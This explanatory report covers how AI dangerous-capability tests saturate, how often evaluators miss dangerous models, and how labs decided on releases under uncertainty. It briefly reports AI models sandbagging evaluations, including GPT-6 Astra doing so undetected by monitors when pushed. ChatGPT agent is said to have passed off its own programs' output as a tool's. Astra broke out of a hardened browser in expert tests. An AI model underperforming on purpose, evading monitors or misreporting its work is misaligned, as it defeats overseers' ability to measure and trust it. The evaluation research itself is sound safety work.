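How long a test stays useful depends on what people use it for. The Virology Capabilities Test can no longer be used as evidence that models are worse than the average virologist, but it could be used for years to compare new models with old ones. If faulty questions limit scores to about 90 percent, models would need about 4.6 years to reach that limit from GPT-5.5's 52 percent at the pace since o3, roughly eight points a year. At the faster pace just before o3, they would need just under two years. Both estimates could be too short, because scores usually rise more slowly near the top of a test.

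### How quickly other tests have saturated

A new test has no trend to extrapolate, so its designers have to estimate how long it will stay useful from what happened to similar tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It distinguishes saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones, where the top scores are close together but well below the maximum, and the scores of better models may later spread out again.

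The saturation index measures the gap between the best and fifth-best models relative to the error expected from a test of that size. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9 percent for benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5 percent for those more than 60 months old. This increase with age was not statistically significant. For planning, the more important finding may be that so many recent tests were already highly saturated.

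But the count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats test size. The index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error. Before calculating the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results.

Suppose the best model scores 62 percent on a 300-question test and the fifth-best scores 54 percent. The index is about 0.80, which counts as high saturation. If it used the actual number of questions, it would be about 0.02, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried other settings for test size, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the benchmarks' ranking changed little. The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling, so the 29 may include stagnated benchmarks.

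The study is more useful for comparing benchmark designs. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. Larger benchmarks also held up better, though this is partly because the formula assigns them a smaller error. Keeping questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to justify abandoning secrecy. Private questions still protect a test against memorized answers.

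Akhtar and colleagues also advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. For a dangerous-capability test, waiting until the top scores are indistinguishable would be too late. The evaluator could instead commit to starting a replacement at the horizon the planning rule gives, such as two hours.

### The chance of missing a dangerous model

The planning rule assumes that evaluators will detect a dangerous model the first time they run a good test on it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) drop this assumption in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* and calculate how far past a danger threshold a model might get before anyone notices.

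They place danger on a single scale, *y*, and write a model's true level as *y*ₜ. The model fails every test above its true level, and it may also fail tests below that level because tests are imperfect. The test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate at which tests around level *y* detect a model that has reached that level. It is a rate per unit of the scale, so it can be greater than 1. The evaluator's estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test detects the ability.

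The probability that the estimate is no higher than a given value *ŷ* is:

F(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ

The estimate can be that low only if every test between *ŷ* and the true level misses the ability. The chance of a miss in a very small step d*u* along the scale is about 1 − *r*(*u*) d*u*. Multiplying these chances over all the steps gives the exponential.

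If the sensitivity *r* is constant, the chance of noticing a model that is *x* units past the threshold is 1 − exp(−*r* × *x*). For a 90 percent chance, *r* × *x* has to be about 2.3, so the model must be 1.15 units past the threshold if *r* is 2 and 11.5 units past it if *r* is 0.2. If one unit is a doubling of the time horizon, and each doubling takes 4.7 months, the delay is about 5 months in the first case and 54 months in the second.

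These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *r* for a real test suite, and Bova and colleagues don't define their scale in doublings. Even the shorter delay of 5 months matters for planning, because it raises the 12-month need in the earlier example to 17 months, almost twice the 9.4 months available.

### Delays, blind spots and competition

An estimate based on the highest detected level tends to be too low. If sensitivity is constant, the average shortfall approaches 1/*r*, which is half a unit when *r* is 2 and five units when *r* is 0.2. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula subtracts the true level from the estimate, which makes the bias negative.

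They also calculated how often evaluators would miss a threshold at level 5 on a scale that ends at 10. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5.

| Coverage | Sensitivity of 2 | Sensitivity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at every level | Almost never missed; average delay 0.5 units | Just under 10% missed; average delay 1.5 units |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% missed; average delay just under 0.5 units | 40% missed; average delay 1.27 units |

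A crossing counts as missed if no test detects it even when models reach level 10. The average delay excludes missed crossings, so the drop from 1.5 to 1.27 units is not an improvement. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity falls, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time in both cases.

A suite can't detect anything beyond its longest task, which creates a similar blind spot. Suppose the danger threshold is a 10-hour horizon and the longest task takes 12 hours. That leaves only about a quarter of a doubling to detect the crossing. With a sensitivity of 2 per doubling, the chance of ever detecting it is about 41 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, the suite would need tasks of up to about 22 hours. An evaluator who stops writing tasks at the danger threshold will therefore probably miss the crossing.

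In the simulations, competition between developers leads to the same kind of blind spot. Bova and colleagues assume that companies spend heavily on new tests at first, then cut back as the pressure to release models grows. The early tests keep the estimate close to the true level for a while, and the danger seems well understood. Then models outgrow those tests, and the estimate quickly falls behind. Large jumps between releases make this worse because evaluators see fewer intermediate models.

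Bova and colleagues assume the fall in spending in their simulation rather than showing that it happens at real companies. They do offer some tentative evidence for it, including the short time that leading developers typically give outside testers. They also warn that, even with better tests, a company under a tight deadline may dismiss a true warning as a false alarm and put its effort into justifying that decision.

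An evaluator who could forecast the next model's level exactly would put every test at or just below that level. For evaluators without such a forecast, Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the level of the best current models and tests for much higher levels. If all the tests are near current models, each underestimate makes the evaluator aim too low in the next round, and the errors build up. If they are all near a distant threshold, nobody sees models approaching it, and the developer may cut its testing budget because nothing seems to be happening.

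They don't give a ratio for dividing the budget. A late start makes the choice harder, because the evaluator has to build the same tests in less time and knows less about how fast models are improving.

### How far the equations can be trusted

The single scale is the weakest assumption. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet they easily complete others that people find hard. One 12-hour task that happens to be easy for models would put the estimate at 12 hours, even if the model failed many two-hour tasks. It also makes little sense to rank an ability in virology against one in hacking. Separate scales for each field would avoid that comparison, but they would not account for the danger from a combination of abilities, which Bova and colleagues leave as an open question.

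The equations also assume that failing one test doesn't affect the chance of passing another. But a single problem can spoil the whole test round, such as the evaluator using poor agent software or the model deliberately underperforming. If the chance of such a problem is 20 percent, the chance of detection can't exceed 80 percent, however far past the threshold the model is.

Bova and colleagues also assume there are no false alarms, although cheating and leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is. They admit that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that evaluators would struggle to work out *r* from real results.

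Past models might still provide a rough estimate of sensitivity. Suppose an evaluator later learns that ten models were one doubling past a threshold and that the original tests detected five of them. Setting 1 − exp(−*r*) equal to 0.5 gives a sensitivity of about 0.7, so the tests would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a model once it was about 3.3 doublings past the threshold. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but a rough one would be better than assuming the tests miss nothing.

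### Precursor capabilities

Developers can gain time by testing for something easier than the dangerous ability itself. A precursor capability is an ability that evaluators expect to appear before a dangerous one. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind using such abilities as a warning. Put together, they make an argument like this:

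1. Evaluators have identified the dangerous abilities that the next models might have.
2. A model can't gain one of these abilities without having its precursor.
3. The tests measure the precursor well, and evaluators bring out the model's full ability.
4. The precursor appears early enough for evaluators to detect it and for the developer to respond.
5. Evaluators track everything that could improve models, including data and algorithms as well as computing power, and can forecast the effect.
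6. No current model has shown the precursor.
7. The developer can therefore continue to train stronger models until the next test round without creating a dangerous one.

The first five statements are assumptions, and only the sixth is a test result. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of the assumptions. When they wrote, evaluators had no track record of forecasting what models would be able to do. Some forecasts can now be checked, and their errors are large enough that the fifth assumption still looks weak.

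#### When the precursor doesn't come first

Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet show rigorously which abilities appear before others. One reply is to choose only precursors that the dangerous ability requires. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) calls these "but for" skills and proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of them and update it regularly. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) gives an example: a model can't reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight unless it can reason that other people can affect it.

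That example is convincing because the harder ability includes the easier one. It is less clear whether one practical skill depends on another. An evaluator might treat writing new attack code as a precursor to breaking into a company's network, but a model could get in with a stolen password instead.

Even a truly necessary precursor may give no warning, because it can appear in the same new model as the dangerous ability if, for example, a new training method improves both at once. The sudden jump in results on AISI's Zero Energy range makes this a realistic possibility.

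#### When the gap is too short

Suppose a developer treats a two-hour time horizon as the precursor and an eight-hour horizon as dangerous. At 4.7 months per doubling, the gap is 9.4 months. If test rounds are six months apart and a model reaches two hours just after one round, the developer finds out with 3.4 months left. Safeguards that take four months to put in place would be late. With rounds two months apart, 7.4 months would remain. Lowering the precursor to one hour would add another 4.7 months, but the developer would be acting earlier and on weaker evidence.

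Developers can't run tests constantly, so Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a safety buffer, with the warning level set below the dangerous one. Developers express the gap in months or in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

A buffer in effective compute runs out sooner when progress speeds up. A fourfold buffer lasts about seven months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about five and a half months if it grows twentyfold.

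Google DeepMind's policy allows for this by letting the company test more often, or change the warning level, if the buffer no longer seems adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gives the company only 10 percent for how often it tests. The review objects that the policy doesn't specify the size of the buffer, and that the company may notice a jump in ability too late to prepare for it. A fixed schedule would be better than relying on staff to notice, but it can't help if a single model passes both levels.

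#### When a model improves after training

People can also improve a model without retraining it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a test of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of them. After Google researchers gave the same model better agent software in Project Naptime, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

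A change that large could take a model past both the precursor and the dangerous level long after its last scheduled test. Evaluators can reduce the risk by retesting released models whenever much better agent software appears. They can also set the warning level lower to allow for future gains, but they have to guess how large those gains will be.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that the problem is more manageable for misuse, because evaluators only have to find what attackers could find, not everything a model can do. Evaluators may also have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training. If a finished model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can still decide not to release it. Evaluators lose their advantage if attackers get the model's weights, since attackers can then experiment with the model just as freely.

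Advance warning matters most when a model could cause harm on its own during training or inside the company, because a test of the finished model may come too late. The assumptions behind precursor tests are also hardest to defend in this case, because a model might deliberately do badly on the tests or reach the dangerous ability by a route that no person would think to test.

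## Building tests that models have not yet outgrown

In January 2026, METR released a larger suite of software tasks, with more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that suite as "nearly saturated". Evaluators can write even longer tasks, but these are becoming very expensive to prepare. They can also build other kinds of test, which measure different things and mislead in different ways.

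### Longer tasks and the people who time them

Long tasks test whether a model can keep work on track for hours or days. They are fairly quick to run. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In theory these take about a day, but repairs, restarts and checks for cheating extend the work to at least one or two weeks.

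The bottleneck is finding out how long each task takes a person. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then averages the times of those who succeed. This is easy for a five-minute task, but for a task that takes several days, METR has to find skilled people with a free week, and some of them will fail.

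As a result, most of the long tasks have only estimated human completion times. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured times fell from six to five.

Timing people on long tasks can be expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants to time three successful human attempts at each of 20 tasks, and each attempt takes 100 hours. If half of all attempts fail, and failed attempts take just as long, the evaluator would need 120 attempts. That is 12,000 hours of work, or about six years for one full-time person. At $100 an hour, the timing alone would cost $1.2 million.

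Estimating how long tasks take people is much cheaper than timing them, and the estimates are adequate for judging the pace of progress, but poor for deciding whether a model has reached a fixed limit such as eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be from about 4 to 23 hours.

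Even measured times can be biased in both directions. METR thinks its times are too long, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as someone who works on it every day. But it averages only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

Long tasks can also mislead because developers train models on similar work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's older suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the newest models, mainly hacking challenges and machine-learning jobs. A developer could train its model on more tasks like these, and one or two extra successes would noticeably raise the model's horizon.

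A long horizon on tidy tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from general test scores are more than 30 times as long.

### Why a horizon above 16 hours is unreliable

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the two groups together set upper and lower limits on the model's ability. If the model solves nearly every task, the data set no upper limit. The fitted curve then drops to 50 percent success at a point beyond most of the tasks, and the location of that point depends mainly on the curve's assumed shape.

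Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks run to 16 hours. A model that could solve 80 percent of all such tasks would solve at least four of the five about 74 percent of the time, but a model that could solve only half would still do so about 19 percent of the time. One faulty task among the five would make the two models even harder to tell apart.

Adding new tasks helps more than running the same five more often. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs would add information only about the last group. After METR went from 14 long tasks to 31, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

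METR has been trying to replace the suite all year. In January, it said it was prioritizing tests for very strong models. Cotra, who works there, doubted that her colleagues could write enough new software tasks to measure models' true horizons through the end of 2026. She guessed that those horizons would exceed 100 hours by then. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

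METR responded with the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. For example, models had to judge philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The open-ended tasks leave models more room to improve, but someone has to mark them by hand. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

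Replacing a suite also disturbs the trend that the new suite was supposed to continue. With the 228-task suite, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, mostly because the tasks had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR had to run old models on the new tasks to check this, and it did so for only 14 of 33, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

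### Cyber ranges with active defenders

AISI described its first two cyber ranges as small, undefended company networks in which the attacker already has access. In May 2026, it announced tougher ranges and the addition of active defenses. Even Zero Energy, the range it reported on in December, had no human defenders.

Adding defenders to a range would test whether a model can avoid notice and recover after being locked out. Defenders also make a range harder without adding steps. If a defender has a 2 percent chance of stopping the attack at each of 32 steps, a model that would otherwise always finish will finish only 52 percent of the time.

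Building the range is the main expense. Zero Energy took five months to build, while a typical successful run cost a few hundred dollars. Human defenders would add wages to every run and might tire or improve between runs. Automated defenders behave more consistently, but a model might succeed by exploiting a weakness that real security teams don't share. With either kind of defender, the evaluator should have human attackers try the same range, because otherwise a model's success could simply mean that the defense was weak.

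### Private question sets

Private questions measure knowledge and troubleshooting. Once specialists have written the questions, checked them and taken the test themselves, rerunning it takes little work, but keeping the questions private takes continuing effort. For example, before METR runs an open-weight model on its private tasks, it has to find a computing provider that won't retain the tasks.

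Keeping a test private protects against memorized answers, but models that know the material can still outgrow it. Cai said in December 2025 that many biology tests were "pretty much saturated". Private tests can also mislead because outsiders can't check them for faulty questions.

Writing harder questions is difficult once models outscore the people who write the answer key. When a model disagrees with the experts, the evaluator can't tell from the key alone who is right. Mueller and Donoughe say the most challenging thing to measure is the help that models might give to people beyond ordinary expert level. One solution is to ask models to predict the results of unpublished experiments, so that the answer comes from the laboratory, but this would make each question much more expensive.

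### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers don't run out of harder questions as quickly, because they can follow up on whatever a model does well. They are good at finding kinds of dangerous help that nobody had thought to test for. A session can take days rather than months. If five specialists each spend two days on a model at $1,000 a day, the wages come to $10,000.

Because the results depend heavily on who is on the team, evaluators should give each team the same instructions and hours, and have it also test the previous model, without telling it which model is which. Red-teamers also face the answer-key problem, because they may not be able to tell whether unfamiliar advice is brilliant or wrong until someone tries it.

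### Tests with specialized biology software

Some newer tests, including SecureBio's ABLE benchmark, measure whether a general-purpose model can operate scientific software such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Mueller and Donoughe report that models used protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a multi-step task. Because of that inconsistency, these tests can still measure improvement.

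These tests need no human participants, so an evaluator can rerun them quickly for the cost of computing and maintenance. Laboratory testing takes longer and costs more, but it matters because a design that scores well in software may still fail. Teran notes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that enzymes designed through plain-language instructions don't always work.

Evaluators may also mistake an improvement in the software for an improvement in the model. To avoid this, they can compare models using one fixed version of the software, then run a second round with the newest version to see what a user could do today. Teran, who interviewed 21 experts in late 2025, expected models to get significantly better at using biology tools within 6 to 18 months, so a test that looks hard now may not stay hard for long.

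### Repeated trials with novices

Laboratory trials measure uplift most directly, but their results arrive late. The table lists the dates of Active Site's trial alongside METR's estimates of models' time horizons on software tasks.

| Date | Active Site's trial | Model and 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First session, June 26 | o3, about 2 hours |
| August 2025 | Last session, August 22 | GPT-5, about 3.6 hours |
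| By December 2025 | Analysis and writing | Claude Opus 4.5, about 5.3 hours |
| February 2026 | Publication | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours |

The trial found little uplift, but its participants used o3 and similar models. By the time the results were available, the longest measured time horizon on software tasks was about six times as long as for those models. The newer measurement is very uncertain, and software tasks aren't laboratory work, but Cai says trends in biology have tended to follow those in other fields. Readers in February 2026 had no direct way to know whether uplift was still small.

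The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the analysis and writing took more than five months. Researchers could therefore share findings much sooner by releasing the planned main result within a few weeks of the last session and publishing the full analysis later. However, people might draw conclusions too early. SecureBio and RAND's later reanalysis changed the likely explanation for the DNA assembly results, so an early release should report the counts without attributing them to a cause.

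Smaller repeated trials would also bring results sooner, but they can detect only large effects. Suppose half of the people using only the internet succeed at a task. With 76 people in each group, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of about 22 percentage points. With 25 in each group, the improvement has to be about 36 points for the same chance of detection. A small trial should therefore focus on one or two tasks that a fair number of novices can do, because even a large trial provides little information if hardly anyone succeeds.

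Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 50 people would cost about $620,000. Combining the internet-only groups from several trials would save money. Each trial would still need some new people in that group, because what novices can find online changes, especially as search engines add AI-written answers.

Between trials, researchers could give each new model the questions that earlier participants asked and have specialists grade the advice. This would take days and would show whether models had stopped making the mistakes that held novices back. It wouldn't show whether people could carry out the advice, so a large improvement would be a reason to run the next trial.

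### Which 2026 tests still have room

| Test | Latest result | What it can still measure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 228-task suite (January) | Unreliable above 16 hours | Weaker models |
| METR's open-ended tasks (November) | None of the AI tests that models designed was useful | Progress on work that requires judgment |
| AISI's Zero Energy (December) | Both Astra models solved it in every completed run | Speed and cost, and weaker models |
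| Irregular's FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra: 63% of easy challenges, 39% of hard, none of the Elite | Progress at all three levels |
| SecureBio's VCT-V2 (July) | GLM-5.2: 56.4% on text-only questions; experts: 21.1% | How far models pull ahead of experts |
| Active Site's second trial | Planned for 2026, no published result | Uplift from newer models |

A score of zero can be as uninformative as a perfect score. FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, for example, can't yet show which of two models is closer to solving them. They are useful mainly because they come with easier levels.

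METR's task of designing AI tests has a similar problem if reviewers record only whether a design is useful, but their finer grades show improvement. Newsroom America reports that some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

### Who pays and who sees unreleased models

METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR gets its money mainly from private philanthropy, and that AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. SecureBio's income is more mixed. It has a multi-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, licenses its tests to several leading developers, and has contracts with the United States government and the European Union's AI Office.

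Licensing gives an evaluator a steadier income than one-off grants, but it makes the evaluator depend on the companies whose models it tests. If the license gives a developer the questions, the evaluator also has to trust the developer to keep them out of training data. Philanthropy avoids both problems, but it may not pay for enough staff. METR warns that it may skip models because of limited capacity, and its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon.

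Evaluators often get only brief access to a model before its release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. A full time horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks, so there was little time to fix a broken task or try better agent software. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

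METR got much deeper access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express reports that the investigation lasted 11 weeks and covered several unreleased models, one of which had finished training only in September or October. But Anthropic's redactions keep the public from checking most of the key evidence. Anthropic made them to avoid helping its competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and any evaluator should ask for the same right.

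Placing outside evaluators inside companies could make such access routine. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of this. But Teran reports growing concern that export controls might apply to model evaluations, which would make it difficult to assess models across borders.

### Do harder tests only postpone saturation?

If models master each new test as quickly as Second Thoughts describes, evaluators will have to keep replacing the tests. For tests based on task length, each replacement takes more work than the last. If time horizons double every four months, raising the longest task from 16 to 128 hours keeps the test useful for one more year. Timing a person on the longer task takes eight times as many hours, and another year would require another eightfold increase. At some point, timing people would take longer than the extra time the test stays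 useful.

That is a strong argument against relying on length alone. Replacing tests is still worthwhile, because a test only has to last long enough for the developer to act on its results and for the evaluator to build the next one. Better defenders or messier tasks can also make a test harder without increasing the hours people must spend on it.

Another option is to measure models on real work, which keeps supplying new tasks. OpenAI did this with its own researchers' requests. Its agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. However, people may give better models harder jobs, so a flat success rate can hide progress. This method would also be difficult to use for most dangerous capabilities. Companies' security teams look for software flaws every day, but there is no comparable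 supply of legitimate work that closely matches a biological attack.

### A design checklist

- **Spread of difficulty.** Include tasks that today's weaker models can do, tasks that only the best can do, and tasks that none can. Check the spacing against models' results as well as human times. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks get barely harder for models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so filling that range with tasks adds little.
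- **Headroom at launch.** Run the best available model with a large token budget before finalizing the test. If the suite has to last 12 months and horizons double every four, a model with a 10-hour horizon will reach 80 hours in that time. The suite then needs a good number of tasks longer than 80 hours, not just one or two.
- **Human baselines.** Time people on at least a sample of the longest tasks, and record their failures. Label every estimated time as an estimate.
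- **One ability per test.** Cai describes building each test around a single skill, so that evaluators can recombine the tests if the threat changes.
- **Secrecy.** Keep a reserve set that no developer sees. If a model scores 60 percent on the main set and 45 percent on a reserve set of equal difficulty, leaked questions are a likely explanation.
- **Overlap with the old suite.** Run several older models on the new tasks before developers withdraw them, so that a change in the tasks doesn't look like a change in the pace of progress.
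- **A fixed date for review.** Set it before launch, for example every three months, and name the score that will trigger work on a replacement even sooner. Publish both, so that a developer in a hurry can't quietly put off the decision.

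## Deciding what to do when tests cannot rule a capability out

If models outgrow a test suite before its replacement is ready, the developer has to decide what to do with its next model without clear evidence of whether that model has the dangerous capability.

### What a pass or a failure proves

Barnett and Thiergart point out that a test can set a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper one, because better elicitation might have brought out more.

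A model's failure on a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that the test would have caught the ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model can help a novice make a known pathogen. One more test result changes that estimate as follows.

| Result | New estimate |
|---|---|
| The model fails a test that detects the ability 90 percent of the time | 2% |
| The model fails a test that detects the ability 30 percent of the time | 15% |
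| The model passes a saturated test that 90 percent of models without the ability also pass | 22% |

The first two rows are based on the assumption that a model without the ability always fails, and the last on the assumption that a model with it always passes. Passing the saturated test hardly changes the estimate.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's failure on a test is reassuring only if evaluators have considered every route to harm that an attacker could find. The test must also measure something the attacker can't do without. A model that narrowly fails a test of each skill may still be dangerous, because it might pick up what it lacks from material in a user's prompt.

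A model could also deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted.

Refusals are easier to deal with. OpenAI counts them as successes when it checks a model against a threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a limited, safe answer 30 percent of the time, which made it look weaker than it was.

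### The remaining choices

A developer that can't rule out a capability can treat the threshold as crossed and apply the safeguards that go with it. It can pay for better evidence, such as a laboratory trial. It can limit the riskiest capabilities to vetted users, or delay the release. It can also argue that its safeguards make serious harm unlikely, rather than that the model is incapable.

If a developer argues that a model is safe because of its safeguards, evaluators have to test the safeguards instead of the capability. Those tests can't rule out failure either, because someone else may get past a filter that red-teamers couldn't. The argument also depends on keeping the model's weights secret, so a developer that publishes them can hardly use it.

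### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when a model reaches a threshold or when the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below one.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with expert red-teaming, virology questions and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. A summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that these tests could not rule out that the model helped enough to require ASL-3. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level up. Deciding how much help was too much required judgment, and Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 without settling the question.

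Anthropic could do this because the protections were ready. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed them, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared them in anticipation of its next models. They included filters that check questions and answers for weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

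Anthropic left open the possibility of removing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI had mixed results to interpret when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. The results below come from the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Above the average human score of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
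| Correcting laboratory protocols, 108 questions | OpenAI's best model so far, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | Above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, but below the expert consensus of 80% |
| Ten specialist questions that require searching the literature | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Running a protein-design tool | Failed, then presented the output of its own substitute programs as the tool's |
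| Seven experts using the model for 3 to 5 hours each | Average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 |

Even the comparison with experts was unstable. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 scored 43 percent on the protocol questions, one point above the median expert. After OpenAI did more to remove contamination from leaked answers, o3's score fell below the median expert's.

OpenAI's threshold concerns meaningful help to a novice, which none of these results measured. The seven experts thought the model would be especially useful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

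OpenAI treated the model as High in biology anyway, while stating that it had no definitive evidence. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements can add up to a large one. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before. If every release scores three points higher than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, but ten releases add 30 points. OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5.

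OpenAI's policy requires certain security controls for a High model, but the forum post *ChatGPT Agent* argues that the standard is so vague that outsiders couldn't disprove a claim to have met it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

In cybersecurity, OpenAI had a clearer rule. It studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It matched each skill with a test and set the score a model would have to reach to be rated High.

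OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High. Failing any one is therefore evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing all three only means that OpenAI can't rule High out. The tests leave a lot uncovered, since the hacking puzzles have planned solutions, the consistency test covers only web applications, and the simulated network has no defenders.

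GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on the consistency test, where it scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. If this test decided the matter, a gap that small separated "ruled out" from "cannot rule out."

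Altman described GPT-5.3-Codex less carefully in public than OpenAI did in the system card. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but the system card says only that OpenAI could not rule this out.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

When OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, it had expert opinions and a few days of preliminary test results. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

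The evidence was much stronger by September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known software flaws. That score put no upper limit on Astra's ability, and Astra might have seen some of the flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

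These examples demonstrated the dangerous ability itself, and OpenAI had no such demonstrations for its two earlier decisions. The decision still required some judgment, because one way to meet the Critical threshold is to find and exploit flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems, and the experts' examples covered only a browser and an operating system. But going from a few systems to many is a smaller inference than going from quiz answers to a novice's success in a laboratory.

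Because OpenAI had concluded that Astra had the capability, it then had to base its case for release on safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to talk it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts resemble each other and so are not independent, and OpenAI also has further filters and applies stricter rules to suspicious accounts. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

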